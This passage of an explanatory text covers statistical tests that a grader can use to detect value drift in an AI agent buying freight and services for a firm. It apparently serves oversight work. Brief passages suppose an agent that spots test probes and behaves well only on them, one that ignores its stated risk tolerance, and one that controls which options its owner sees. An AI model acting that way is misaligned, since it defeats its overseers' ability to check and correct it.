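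The method ignores dates, so the second preference may belong to a different context rather than a later time. Liang cites a study of people's financial decisions in six areas, where a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30% of the subjects. The other subjects' choices look inconsistent when the areas are pooled, even if their preferences in each area never change.

A graph can help the grader tell whether an agent's choices differ by context or by date. The grader draws a point for each choice and a line between any two that contradict each other, then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. *What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) shows that the smallest number of colours needed equals the smallest number of groups free of pairwise contradictions, and uses this to sort people in Dutch labour data into types. If two colours are enough for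 an agent's log and the choices switch from one colour to the other in June, the agent probably changed. If the colours vary with the supplier or the day of the week, the agent has two standing policies. The grader still has to run GARP within each group, because a group with no pairwise contradictions can contain a longer cycle.

Repeated menus allow a more direct comparison. Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, counts how many answers a person reverses between each pair of rounds of the same questions, then computes the variance of those counts. A person who draws at random from a fixed mix of preferences should reverse about the same number of answers between any two rounds. If the person's preferences change partway, rounds on the same side of the change agree more closely than rounds on opposite sides, so the variance is larger.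 The furniture importer's agent faces a similar insurance decision for every cargo, which gives a grader repeated questions of this kind.

### A formal test for one change

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, derive a test for a single change at an unknown date τ. Before that date the buyer maximises a utility function v(x), and from then on it maximises

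v(x) + α·x,

where α holds one positive number per good, the extra utility that each unit now brings. The function v is increasing and concave, and stays the same throughout. This makes the test stricter than checking the two parts separately, which would allow the later utility function to have nothing in common with the earlier one.

The purchases fit a change at τ if there are numbers vₜ, λₜ > 0 and α such that, for all entries s and t,

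- vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) when t < τ
- vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) − α·(xₛ − xₜ) when t ≥ τ
- αᵢ ≤ λₜpₜᵢ for every good i when t ≥ τ.

The first line is Afriat's inequality. The second follows from the same reasoning with the new term included. A buyer at its best bundle values one more unit of each good at λₜ times its price. After the change, α accounts for part of that value, so v must account for the rest, λₜpₜ − α. Because v is concave, a straight line extended from xₜ at those rates never falls below it, which gives the inequality. The third line keeps the rates from being negative, since v must be increasing.

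For entries 3 and 5, with the change at entry 5, the first two lines become

v₅ ≤ v₃ − 4,000λ₃ and v₃ ≤ v₅ − 4,000λ₅ + 4(α_B − α_A).

Without α, these inequalities have no solution, which is why the agent failed GARP. Adding them with α included gives α_B − α_A ≥ 1,000(λ₃ + λ₅), which has solutions.

Utility has no natural unit, so Aprem and Krishnamurthy first fix v and λ at the first purchase. Many values of α may still fit, and they choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. If λ₃ is 1, the smallest change is α_A = 0 and α_B = 2,000, which means each unit of B became worth at least $2,000 more to the agent. B's price at entry 5 was $2,000, so with its old tastes the agent would have bought that bundle only if B had been free. Because α cannot be negative, the test represents a lost taste for A as a gained taste for B.

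#### Noisy choices

With noisy data, the inequalities may fail for every candidate date τ. The grader then adds an allowance Φ to the right-hand side of the first two lines and finds, for each τ, the smallest Φ that makes all the inequalities hold. The estimated date is the τ with the smallest Φ. The program also needs a minimum for the λs, such as λₜ ≥ 1, because otherwise shrinking all the other numbers could make Φ arbitrarily small. Krishnamurthy sets this minimum when solving Afriat's original inequalities.

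Aprem and Krishnamurthy then test whether noise could account for the remaining misfit. They multiply the allowance in each inequality by λₜ, solve again at the estimated date, and compare the result with simulated noise. They reject the model if noise alone would rarely require an allowance that large. Their null hypothesis is that the buyer fits the model with one change, so failing to reject it does not show that a change took place. A grader should first run the test with α fixed at zero to confirm that constant values plus noise cannot explain the contradictions.

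The method assumes that the measured quantities contain random errors with a known distribution. An agent's log normally records quantities exactly, so these errors have to represent the agent's own mistakes. The grader would need to estimate the size of those mistakes from a period when nobody suspects a change of values.

#### Comparison with a running total

Engineers often detect changes with the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM. For each new observation, it takes the logarithm of how much likelier that observation would be if the change had happened than if it had not, and adds this to a running total that never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In Aprem and Krishnamurthy's version, the utility functions before and after the change are known, and only the date of the change is unknown.

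They compared the two methods in 1,000 simulations of a buyer of two goods whose utility function changed at the 26th purchase. They judged that the revealed-preference method balanced detections against false alarms about as well as CUSUM, considering that it wasn't given either utility function. But it needs the complete record, while CUSUM can run as the decisions arrive.

CUSUM is better suited to the risky choices in a log, because the principal has already stated the correct risk tolerance. Suppose an agent with a tolerance of $25,000 would accept a gamble like entry 6 by mistake one time in 20, and an agent with a tolerance of $100,000 would accept it 19 times in 20. Each acceptance adds ln 19 ≈ 2.9 to the total, and each refusal subtracts 2.9. With a threshold of 5, two acceptances in a row trigger the alarm.

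#### A test on search data

Aprem and Krishnamurthy also tried their method on a 2005 game run by Yahoo! and O'Reilly Media, in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies. For two rival wireless standards, WiFi and WiMAX, they used each standard's popularity in Yahoo! searches as the price and its share price in the game as the quantity. The data for 1 to 29 April failed GARP, but the data for 1 to 17 April passed. Using their test, they dated the change to 18 April and attributed it entirely to WiMAX, which matched Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip at about that time.

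The match is encouraging, but it is one event in one market, and the researchers found the explanation after they had the date. The players had also learned something about WiMAX, and their values probably hadn't changed.

### Why the number of changes must be limited

Adams and his coauthors use the same linear term in their tobacco study, but they apply it only to tobacco and give it a new value in each period, so tastes can change at every date. They prove that this model can explain any record in which the buyer never buys exactly the same quantity of tobacco in two periods.

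The proof replaces changes in taste with changes in price. A buyer whose taste for tobacco has shifted by αₜ acts like one with the old tastes who faces a price of pₜ − αₜ/λₜ. The analyst can choose αₜ to make this virtual price as high as necessary. If the virtual price is high enough in every period, tobacco outweighs everything else in the budget, so the bundles rank by how much tobacco they contain, and a ranking by a single quantity has no cycles.

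Shifting values could therefore explain nearly any agent's contradictions, so testing that explanation is useful only if the test limits how values may change. Aprem and Krishnamurthy, for example, let values change on only one date. Adams and colleagues instead measure the smallest total change in values that fits the decisions, again by the sum of squares.

They applied this to British households between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. They followed the cohort aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided by education and by how much they smoked. The price rise alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved further against tobacco in the more educated group, while heavy smokers showed no significant difference by education. The survey covered different households each year, so these results depend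 on the assumption that people within each education group kept their rank from lightest to heaviest smoker.

Rising incomes also made changes in taste harder to detect, because a buyer with a growing budget may never make a choice that conflicts with an earlier one. Suppose the firm had doubled its budget before entry 5 and the agent had bought 8 A and 16 B. That bundle would have cost $32,000 at entry 3's prices, far more than the agent had then, so the two choices would not conflict even though the agent's tastes had changed just as much. Adams and colleagues therefore estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money for its previous bundle. A grader can't rerun past decisions this way and should expect to miss some changes when a business is growing.

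### Coherence without alignment

All these methods rely on contradictions between decisions, and an agent that pursued the wrong aims from the first entry provides none. An agent that maximises an increasing utility function without error satisfies GARP on every possible set of budgets, even if the principal would hate that function. A pass is therefore no evidence that a competent agent has the right values rather than the wrong ones. An agent with the right values that makes occasional slips may even score worse than a competent agent with the wrong ones.

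This argument only partly applies to the dominance and risk-tolerance tests, because they use information from outside the choices, namely the principal's preference for more money and its stated risk tolerance. Neither test can show whether the firm wanted service A or service B.

A change in values, like a fault present from the start, can leave the record consistent. It creates an inconsistency only if the menus bring the old values into conflict with the new. Suppose the agent buys 4 A and 12 B when A is dearer, and 12 A and 4 B when B is dearer. Its values may be stable and it may be responding to prices, or it may have developed a taste for A just as A became cheaper. The purchases satisfy GARP either way. A change in risk tolerance also leaves no trace if the agent would have made the same choices among the gambles on offer before and after it.

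### Adding the principal's own choices

The remedy is to pool the agent's choices with some that the principal made. Suppose the agent bought 4 A and 12 B in the first month at entry 3's prices, and 4 A and 8 B in the second month at entry 5's. These two purchases are consistent with each other. But before handing over the job, the firm's owner had spent $20,000 on 8 A and 4 B at entry 3's prices. That choice contradicts the agent's second purchase just as entry 3 contradicted entry 5, so adding one purchase by the owner is enough to make the record fail a test that the agent's own choices passed.

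If the principal's choices and the agent's choices each pass alone but fail when pooled, the agent was not maximising any increasing utility function that fits the principal's choices. If the pooled choices pass, at least one increasing utility function fits them all, but the agent may be maximising a different one that would conflict with the principal on menus that haven't come up yet. More choices by the principal, on more varied menus, rule out more of these alternatives.

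The same method works for risk. If the owner once declined a gamble like entry 2, the owner's tolerance is at most $31,200. If the agent's only decision was to accept entry 6, that decision fits any tolerance from $62,300 upwards, but no tolerance fits both the agent's decision and the owner's. The owner's past gambles also provide a check on the owner's stated tolerance, which may be wrong.

To separate drift from a fault that was there from the start, the grader can pool the two records, adding the agent's choices to the principal's one at a time and noting the dates of those that conflict. Conflicts from the first week suggest that the agent never had the right aims. If they start in June, and similar menus before June caused none, the agent probably changed. Principals make mistakes too, so a single conflict is weak evidence, and Liang's rule about how many choices a second preference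 must explain applies here too. A permutation check can help if the grader shuffles the labels "principal" and "agent" instead of the dates.

Choices the owner only approved are easier to collect but are less reliable evidence of what the owner prefers. An owner who clicks "approve" on one proposed booking has not rejected the alternatives unless they were on the screen. If the agent decides which options the owner sees, it also influences the standard the grader will judge it by. Cases where the owner saw all the options and overruled the agent are more useful, because they record a deliberate preference.

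### Innocent causes of a real change

Even a well-dated break may not reflect a change in the agent's values. New information is probably the most common cause. Intel's announcement changed what WiMAX shares seemed to be worth. Adams and colleagues studied years when British smokers were learning about heart disease, though they left a formal test of that link to later work. A grader can check what information the agent received just before the break and whether only the choices relevant to it changed. If a report of poor workmanship made the agent abandon service A, its attitude to risk should have stayed the same. In the log that changed too, so such a report would not fully explain the break.

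A larger budget cannot by itself cause a GARP violation, but an unrecorded limit on purchases can. Suppose that by entry 5 the supplier of service A was limiting each customer to four units. The agent bought all four and could not have bought 8 A and 4 B, so entry 5 no longer contradicts entry 3.

The principal may also have changed their mind. If they began asking for more of service B in May, the agent should have switched from A to B then. The grader should therefore date the principal's choices and look for a break before pooling them. Choices from before the break should be compared only with the agent's decisions from the same period. If the principal made too few choices to show a break, the grader should ask them whether the firm's needs changed, preferably before showing them what the agent bought.

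## Simulations of how often aimless choices pass

Entries 3 and 5 of the log violate GARP. If they had satisfied it, the grader would have learned very little, because an agent that divided the firm's money at random would usually have passed too.

Suppose a random agent is equally likely to choose any division of the $20,000 between services A and B. It could have afforded entry 3's bundle at entry 5's prices only if it spent at least two-thirds of its money in entry 3 on A, which was the more expensive service then. It could have afforded entry 5's bundle at entry 3's prices only if it spent at least two-thirds of its money in entry 5 on B. Each has a probability of one third, and the agent violates GARP only if both happen, so a random agent fails one time in nine. A grader who thought the agent equally likely to be consistent or random should raise the probability that it is consistent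 from 50% to only 53% after a pass.

### Power, area and predictive success

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed using this failure rate as the measure of a test's power. No simple formula covers longer records, so a program estimates the rate by simulation:

1. Keep the prices and the budget of every entry.
2. Replace each purchase with a random one. To make every division of the budget equally likely, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each good, compute −ln u, and spend on each good in proportion to the result.
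3. Check the random record against GARP, and repeat the procedure at least 1,000 times. The power is the share of random records that fail.

Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, uses the opposite quantity, the area, which is the share of all possible outcomes that a theory allows. For GARP the area is one minus Bronars's power, or 8/9 for entries 3 and 5. Selten then scores a theory by

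m = r − a,

where r is the share of observed outcomes that fit the theory and a is its area. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, apply this score to shoppers, with r as the share who pass. They wanted to know whether a pass was a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost anything would pass. A score near 1 means that nearly everyone passed a test that random choices nearly always fail. A score near zero means that people did about as well as random choices.

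Predictive success evaluates a test across many buyers, but a grader usually has only one agent. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for a single buyer that starts by assuming the choices are random. The test keeps the budgets in place, shuffles the proportions in which the buyer combined the goods, and computes the CCEI of each shuffled record. If only 1% of the shuffled records score as high as the real one, random choice is a poor explanation. The test can't rule out random choice for an agent that always buys the goods in the same proportions, even though that agent is consistent, because shuffling changes nothing.

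### Why more goods mean fewer contradictions

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that random choices contradict each other less often as the number of goods grows, even though weighing more goods is harder. In their illustration with two budgets, the share of possible choices that pass the consistency test is 40/49, or about 0.82, with two goods and about 0.95 with three.

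They prove that for a fixed number of purchases T, the area with K goods satisfies

A ≥ 1 − C e^(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles among the T purchases and c is a positive constant that depends on the prices. The share of possible behaviour that violates GARP therefore shrinks exponentially as goods are added. The proof requires relative prices to stay within fixed limits, and the differences between price lists not to fade as the number of goods grows. Ten purchases already allow about 1.1 million cycles, so the formula guarantees little when there are few goods.

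This happens because every cycle includes at least one entry where the agent could have afforded another entry's bundle even though prices, relative to its budget, were higher on average than at the other entry. That is possible only if the other bundle was concentrated on the goods that happened to be cheap. Random spending over many goods is seldom so lopsided, just as 100 coin tosses seldom give 70 heads.

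Entries 3 and 5 show what happens if the firm buys more services. Suppose half of them cost $2,000 and half cost $1,000, and then the prices swap. The agent contradicts itself only if it spends at least two-thirds of its money on the more expensive half both times.

| Number of services | Chance of spending that much on the dearer half once | Chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
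| 4 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

Crawford and Tian also ran simulations in which they matched the spread of prices to scanner data on nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, more than 90% of random records passed once there were nine goods, and more than 95% once there were 11. Doubling the record to 20 purchases raised these thresholds only to 13 and 15 goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95% of random records passed at 20 goods.

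Buyers can still fail the test when the shopping list is long. Kader found 396 households whose grocery purchases violated GARP, possibly because real buyers concentrate their spending far more than random ones. Given these figures, passing is weaker evidence of consistency, but failing is as informative as before.

### Agents that choose among quotes

Most of the furniture importer's decisions are choices among a few freight quotes, where Crawford and Tian's theorem doesn't apply directly. A similar problem arises, though, because an aimless choice can fail a dominance test only if one quote dominates another, and this becomes rarer as quotes are compared on more attributes. If two quotes have independent random scores on K attributes, one dominates the other with probability 2^(1−K), which is 50% with two attributes and 0.2% with ten. Faster carriers usually charge more, which makes dominance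 rarer still.

Suppose an agent picks at random from three such quotes on each of 200 bookings, with ten attributes per quote and no quote repeated. On average, it would choose 0.4 dominated options and produce 0.08 contradictory pairs of bookings. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence that the agent had weighed the attributes at all.

Merging attributes helps if the principal agrees that the distinctions between them don't matter. The importer presumably cares about the total price, not how a carrier divides it into freight, fuel and handling charges. If such merging reduces ten attributes to three, the chance that one of two random quotes dominates the other rises from 0.2% to 25%.

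### What else raises power

A revealed-preference test can detect inconsistent choices only if budgets cross, meaning that each allows some bundle the other doesn't. A budget that keeps growing may never cross the earlier ones, so the test can miss a change in taste. In *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, Sippel (1996) found only one crossing in 41 years of American spending data.

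More purchases help most when there are few goods. If the prices of entries 3 and 5 each recur for n months with the same budget, a random agent violates GARP with probability

(1 − (2/3)ⁿ)².

With two services, the test would catch a random agent 75% of the time after five months at each set of prices and 97% of the time after ten. With 20 services, it would catch a random agent only 24% of the time after ten months at each set of prices.

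Another remedy is to assume more about the principal. Crawford and Tian examined separability, the assumption that trade-offs within a group of goods do not depend on purchases outside it. With 24 goods and ten purchases, essentially every random record satisfied GARP. When they required consistency within three groups of eight goods as well as overall, 73% passed. With six groups of four, 7% passed. When they also assumed that the groups' utilities add up, the pass rates were 66% and 0.5%. Unlike sorting decisions into contexts, this method does not remove comparisons. But an agent may fail because the assumed groups are wrong, so the grader should agree on them with the principal beforehand.

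For gambles, the grader can also require the agent to respect first-order dominance. Suppose again that A and B are tickets on the two sides of a fair coin. Buying more of the pricier ticket than of the cheaper one is then an error even in a single purchase, and a random agent makes it one time in three. The chance of catching a random agent in two purchases rises from 11% to 56%. In simulations by Polisson and colleagues, adding this requirement caught at least 88% of the random records that had passed GARP.

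Tolerating small violations lowers the test's power to detect random choices. Sippel generated random purchases for three sets of real budgets, and almost 90% of the records passed when a CCEI of at least 0.95 counted as consistent. The loss of power depends on the budgets. Polisson and colleagues found that random choices from 50 two-asset budgets had a negligible chance of reaching a CCEI of even 0.9. A grader who wants to excuse small errors should therefore simulate the effect on the log's own menus before choosing a threshold.

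### Power against drift

A test that catches most random agents can still miss an agent whose values have drifted, because that agent doesn't choose at random. Suppose the prices of entries 3 and 5 alternate for 20 months, so that a random agent would violate GARP 97% of the time. The drifting agent spends 60% of its money on A until June and 40% afterwards, whatever the prices. It never spends as much as two-thirds on either service, so its record satisfies GARP no matter where June falls in the 20 months. To notice the change, the grader would need to compare purchases made at the same prices.

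The test would detect the agent's change from spending 60% of its money on A to spending 40% if the prices were closer together. If one service costs r times as much as the other and the prices then swap, the agent contradicts itself only if it spends more than r/(1 + r) of its money on the more expensive service both times. This is two-thirds when r is 2, but only 52% when r is 1.1. If A cost $1,100 and B $1,000 in May, and the prices swapped in June, this change would violate GARP. But in each month the agent could have bought the other month's bundle with only about $290 to spare. The CCEI would be 0.985, so the agent would still pass with a threshold of 0.95.

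A more realistic alternative to uniform random choice is to recombine choices that people actually made on each budget, as Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) do in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. In one of their examples, two people each choose from two budgets without contradicting themselves, and Bronars's method gives a power of about 12%. Recombining their choices produces a contradiction 25% of the time if the choices are suitably placed near the point where the budget lines cross, and never otherwise. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used the same approach and found a power of 8% to 26% for a language model, compared with at least 95% for people, so a power figure based on people may not apply to an agent.

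In *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, Hjertstrand (2019) starts with buyers' actual choices and randomises a share of the spending. For one group of people who each chose from eight budgets, the test's average power (its chance of finding an inconsistency) was 74% when all the spending was random, 28% when half was, and 12% when a fifth was. Gradual drift in an agent's choices may be similarly hard to detect.

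A grader can adapt these simulations to estimate how often the test would detect drift. The program replaces the random agents with agents that choose from the menus in the log, following the principal's known trade-offs until some date and different ones afterwards. The share of these agents that fail the test is its power to detect that particular change. If the power is 5%, a pass is almost no evidence about whether the change took place.

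### Accumulated logs and designed probes

The menus in an ordinary log reflect what the firm needed and what suppliers offered. A grader who can insert test decisions, or probes, can choose menus on which the old and new values would conflict. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) shows that combining well-chosen decisions can make a test much harder to pass by chance. Random choices passed its individual tests, which each checked consistency across a pair of decisions, 6% to 43% of the time, but passed its strictest full test only about once in ten million.

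Even with carefully chosen budgets, many random records pass when there are many goods. Crawford and Tian simulated a common laboratory design that fixes its budgets in advance and discards those that are unlikely to cross. With 25 purchases and 20 goods, 60% of random records passed, against 99% with prices like those in the scanner data. They also tried an adaptive design, which sets each new budget so that the buyer can just afford the previous bundle. With ten goods, 97% of random records passed under this design, against 77% with ordinary prices, because an extreme price could move the next budget so far that it hardly crossed the others. Probes should therefore vary two or three attributes and hold the rest fixed.

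If the agent's choice in a probe takes effect, the principal pays for a purchase or bears a risk that it may not have wanted. If the choice isn't meant to take effect, the grader must keep the agent from placing a real order and should remove the probe from the agent's notes so that a fictitious supplier doesn't influence later bookings.

The agent may also recognise a probe, for example from prices that swap exactly or a carrier with no history. An agent that has drifted could then choose as the principal would wish on the probes and follow its new values everywhere else, so its passes would not be evidence about its real bookings. The grader can make this less likely by taking old menus, changing one or two prices, and sending them through the usual channel at the usual times. Comparing the probes with real decisions on similar menus also helps. If the agent favours the cheaper carrier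 on every probe but not in its ordinary bookings, the grader should trust the bookings.

### Narrowing the implied range

Random choices can also appear to come from a steady risk tolerance. If n gambles have different break-even tolerances, an agent with a fixed tolerance accepts every gamble whose break-even is below its own tolerance and declines the rest. Only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns fit. For the three gambles in the log, that is four patterns out of eight, so an agent that tossed a coin each time would look consistent half the time. With ten gambles, it would look consistent 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time. If the grader also requires the answers to match the stated tolerance, only one pattern passes.

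A log can reveal drift only if it includes a gamble whose break-even tolerance lies between the agent's old and new tolerances. Suppose the gambles' break-even tolerances are scattered evenly at random between zero and $100,000, and the agent applies its stated tolerance of $25,000 without error. The range of tolerances consistent with its choices is then about $9,500 wide on average after 20 gambles, and about $1,000 after 200.

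Probes narrow the range of possible risk tolerances much faster. Entries 1 and 2 leave a range of $20,800 to $31,200. A 50-50 gamble to win $25,000 or lose $12,500 has a break-even tolerance of $26,000, the middle of that range, so an agent applying a tolerance of $25,000 declines it. The agent then accepts gambles with prizes of $22,500 and $23,750, each with a loss of half the prize. Each answer halves the range, leaving $24,700 to $26,000 after three probes. It would take about 150 randomly scattered gambles in a log to narrow the range as much.

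Such precision is rarely worth having. At the stated tolerance, wrongly declining the $23,750 gamble would cost the firm the equivalent of only $66, so a wrong answer could easily be a slip. If the firm had stated a range of $20,000 to $30,000, the grader could use two gambles whose break-even tolerances lie just outside it. The agent should accept a gamble to win $19,000 or lose $9,500, and decline one to win $29,000 or lose $14,500. One of these answers would change if the agent's tolerance drifted below $19,700 or above $30,100. An agent answering at random would get both right one time in four, but only one time in 64 would it do so in three successive rounds.

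## Laboratory and field evidence from people and firms

A grader can simulate random agents to estimate how easily a record could pass by luck. To judge a record that fails, the grader also needs to know how often ordinary people contradict themselves when their values haven't changed. The best figures come from experiments where people make dozens of investment choices in one sitting, which leaves little time for their attitude to risk to change.

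### Fifty investment choices in one session

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) asked 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, to make 50 choices each. In every round, the subject saw a budget line on a screen and clicked on a point that divided tokens between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. This was like buying tickets on the two sides of a coin toss at prices that changed every round, though in some sessions the odds were one third and two thirds. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid subjects their earnings from it, so any choice could affect how much they were paid.

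Most subjects came close to perfect consistency. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, whose CCEI averaged only 0.60. None of them exceeded 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested in 1991. Choi and colleagues call that figure purely subjective and say there is no natural threshold. They also found that its power to exclude random choice depends heavily on the length of the record:

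| Choices in the record | Random choosers with no contradiction | CCEI above 0.95 | CCEI above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

A score of 0.95 is therefore strong evidence against random choice after 50 of these rounds and weak evidence after ten.

One subject's record would mislead a grader looking for a change in risk tolerance. When the two prices were far apart, the subject put every token in the cheaper account, as someone indifferent to risk would. When the prices were close, the subject split the tokens almost evenly, as an extremely cautious person would. Each habit fits expected utility, but no single risk tolerance fits both, so the range of risk tolerances implied by all the choices would be empty. The prices came in random order, so the choices don't divide into an earlier habit and a later one. Choi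 and colleagues explain the pattern as a fixed aversion to losses, with losses measured relative to the safe even split, and found a significant degree of it in over half of their subjects.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues later gave members of a Dutch household panel 25 rounds of the same task. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), they found that consistency varied widely, and that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after accounting for other differences between households. This suggests that the scores reflect something about how people handle money outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

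### Three assets and stricter requirements

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (*Ever Since Allais*, 2025) repeated the experiment with three equally likely states and a separate ticket for each. They had 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA play 50 rounds each, then scored each student's record against three requirements, using the CCEI's scale from 0 to 1.

| Requirement | Students who met it perfectly | Students who scored above 0.95 |
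|---|---|---|
| Fits some increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Also respects first-order dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Fits expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Perfect respect for dominance is a strict standard. Because the states were equally likely, a student made an error by buying even slightly more of a pricier ticket than of a cheaper one. When two prices are nearly equal, a careless click can cause this error and lose the student almost no money. But most students also scored below 0.95, so careless clicks of this kind can't explain all the errors.

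For 85% of the students, the shortfall from dominance was larger than the further shortfall from expected utility. Most of their inconsistency therefore came from violating dominance, a standard that applies whatever a person's attitude to risk. Theories that relax expected utility but keep dominance would explain few of their choices better. But the experiment used only known and equal odds, so it can't show how people treat rare losses such as a sunken cargo.

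With three goods, purchases can form a cycle even when no two of them contradict each other. But every student who violated GARP had at least one contradictory pair, so checking pairs was enough to find every inconsistent student. It also gave the same CCEI as the full check for all but four students. The number of cycles is a misleading measure of inconsistency, because a few bad purchases can form a huge number of cycles with others. The median student had seven cycles, while a tenth of the students had more than 180,000.

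### Setting a threshold

A grader who applied the 0.95 threshold to these students would flag 37% of them for inconsistency, or 72% if the test also required dominance. There is no reason to think any of them had a lasting change of values during the session.

With that many false alarms, a failure is weak evidence of drift. Suppose one agent in 20 has drifted, and the test catches 80% of such agents. If the stable agents failed as often as the students did, only about 10% of the agents that failed would have drifted. The grader could lower the threshold to 0.83, which 90% of the students reached. But an agent whose values have changed can easily score above that. The drifting agent in the example with close prices scored 0.985.

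Entries 3 and 5 of the log have a CCEI of 0.8, which is lower than more than 90% of the students' scores. The students had many more opportunities to contradict themselves, because each made 50 purchases and faced larger price differences. So the contradiction in the log is large by human standards, whatever caused it.

Any threshold must also suit the length of the record, because adding choices can create contradictions but never removes one. Dembo and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 25 choices from each student's 50 and scored them for dominance. The average score was 0.908 on the samples and 0.875 on the full records. A grader who compared 25 bookings from the spring with 50 from the autumn could therefore see the score fall by 0.03 even if the agent had not changed. Drawing equal-sized samples from both periods, as Dembo and colleagues did, removes this effect.

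These rates matter most when a grader wants to pool the principal's choices with the agent's. If the firm's owner is about as consistent as a Berkeley student, the owner's past purchases will probably contain contradictions before the agent's are added. The grader should score the owner's record alone first, and count only the additional contradictions against the agent. An AI agent may be much more or less consistent than a student, so its threshold should come from its own record during a period when nobody suspects a change.

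### Written instructions and past choices

Testing an agent against a stated risk tolerance assumes that the principal stated the right one. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang gives some reason to doubt that. An AI agent that knew nothing about a person predicted 65% of the person's later choices. Giving it written instructions raised this to only 71%, while giving it the person's earlier choices instead raised it to 74%.

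A standard expected-utility model fitted to each person's earlier choices predicted 75% of the later ones, about the same as the AI agent. Both methods failed to predict roughly a quarter of the choices, probably partly because people were inconsistent in the way that Dembo and colleagues measured.

The instructions fell short partly because of how people wrote them. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5 describe each person's preferences from the 13 earlier choices, and predictions from these descriptions were right 73% of the time. The model's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the people's. People wrote more often about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while the model more often used the words "expected" and "value". A principal who struggles to state their risk tolerance could therefore ask a model to draft a statement from their past decisions,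 then correct the draft.

Predictions from instructions were least accurate for people who often violated expected utility. The 13 earlier choices gave each person four chances to reverse a preference in a way the theory forbids, for example by choosing the safer of two lotteries but switching to the riskier one when both chances of winning were reduced by the same proportion. Only 25% of subjects never did so. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions and are harder to put into words. Carelessness may also contribute, since someone who picked lotteries at random would show each reversal half the time.

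People were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of the subjects, and the two methods tied for another 27%. Ellis and Huang asked the subjects which method an agent should use to choose on their behalf. Among those for whom the methods did not tie, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

The owner of the firm in the log may therefore have stated a tolerance of $25,000 in good faith and been wrong. If the owner's past gambles and the agent's both imply a tolerance of about $40,000, the agent has disobeyed its instruction but may be serving the owner better than an obedient agent would. The grader should report both facts and let the owner decide which figure to keep. Ellis and Huang's evidence is indirect, because their subjects wrote a few sentences about small lotteries, whereas a firm that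 sets a numerical tolerance may have thought about it for weeks.

They also found that when instructions and examples pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. If a vendor replaced one model with the other, an agent's choices could shift on that date even though its instructions and examples stayed the same.

### Supermarket purchases

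Researchers studying supermarket purchases cannot set prices to make budgets cross, as experimenters can. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, followed the food purchases of the same households over time, so they did not have to match similar households across different surveys. They found many violations of the revealed-preference axioms, but most had a small money pump index. Once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

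That is a modest conclusion, because a test that allows for error can fail to reject consistency either when shoppers are consistent or when the data are too noisy to tell. Crawford and Pless, by contrast, found that contradictory purchases were very costly for Danish households. How inconsistent ordinary shoppers appear evidently depends heavily on the data and the measure.

Purchases also differ from consumption. A household that buys three packets of coffee on special offer and none the following week may appear to have lost its taste for coffee. Guests, a new baby or a full freezer can also make a household's preferences seem to change, and none of these appear on a till receipt. An agent that buys supplies for a firm can seem inconsistent in the same way, so its log should include the stock on hand at each purchase.

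### Risk tolerance inferred from oil exploration

Oil companies regularly stake large sums on wells with estimated odds and payoffs, so their decisions are well suited to inferring risk tolerance. In 1994 the decision analyst Michael Walls inferred a tolerance of $33 million from one company's record of 60 prospects, 48 bids and eight full interests. A company with a full interest in a prospect bears all of its cost and risk instead of sharing them with partners.

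The share that a company takes is more informative than a simple acceptance. For a 50-50 gamble to win X or lose X/2, an exponential chooser with tolerance T does best with a share of

s = T ln 2 / 1.5X ≈ 0.46 T/X,

up to a maximum of the whole gamble. At the firm's stated tolerance of $25,000, the right share of entry 6 would have been about 19%, which would have been worth about $1,400 to the firm. An agent that took half would reveal a tolerance of about $65,000. One that could have taken any share and took everything would reveal a tolerance of at least $130,000, about twice the bound that applies if it could only accept or decline. The log should therefore record whether the agent could have taken part of a gamble.

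In *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance*, Walls and Dyer (1996) estimated implied utility functions for many petroleum firms from how they allocated money before the returns came in, and compared the results with the firms' size and performance. *Ex ante risk propensity and firm performances*, a University of Texas dissertation on the same industry, explains that researchers had usually measured risk by how much a firm's returns varied afterwards. If risk and performance are both measured from returns in the same period, researchers can't tell which caused the other.

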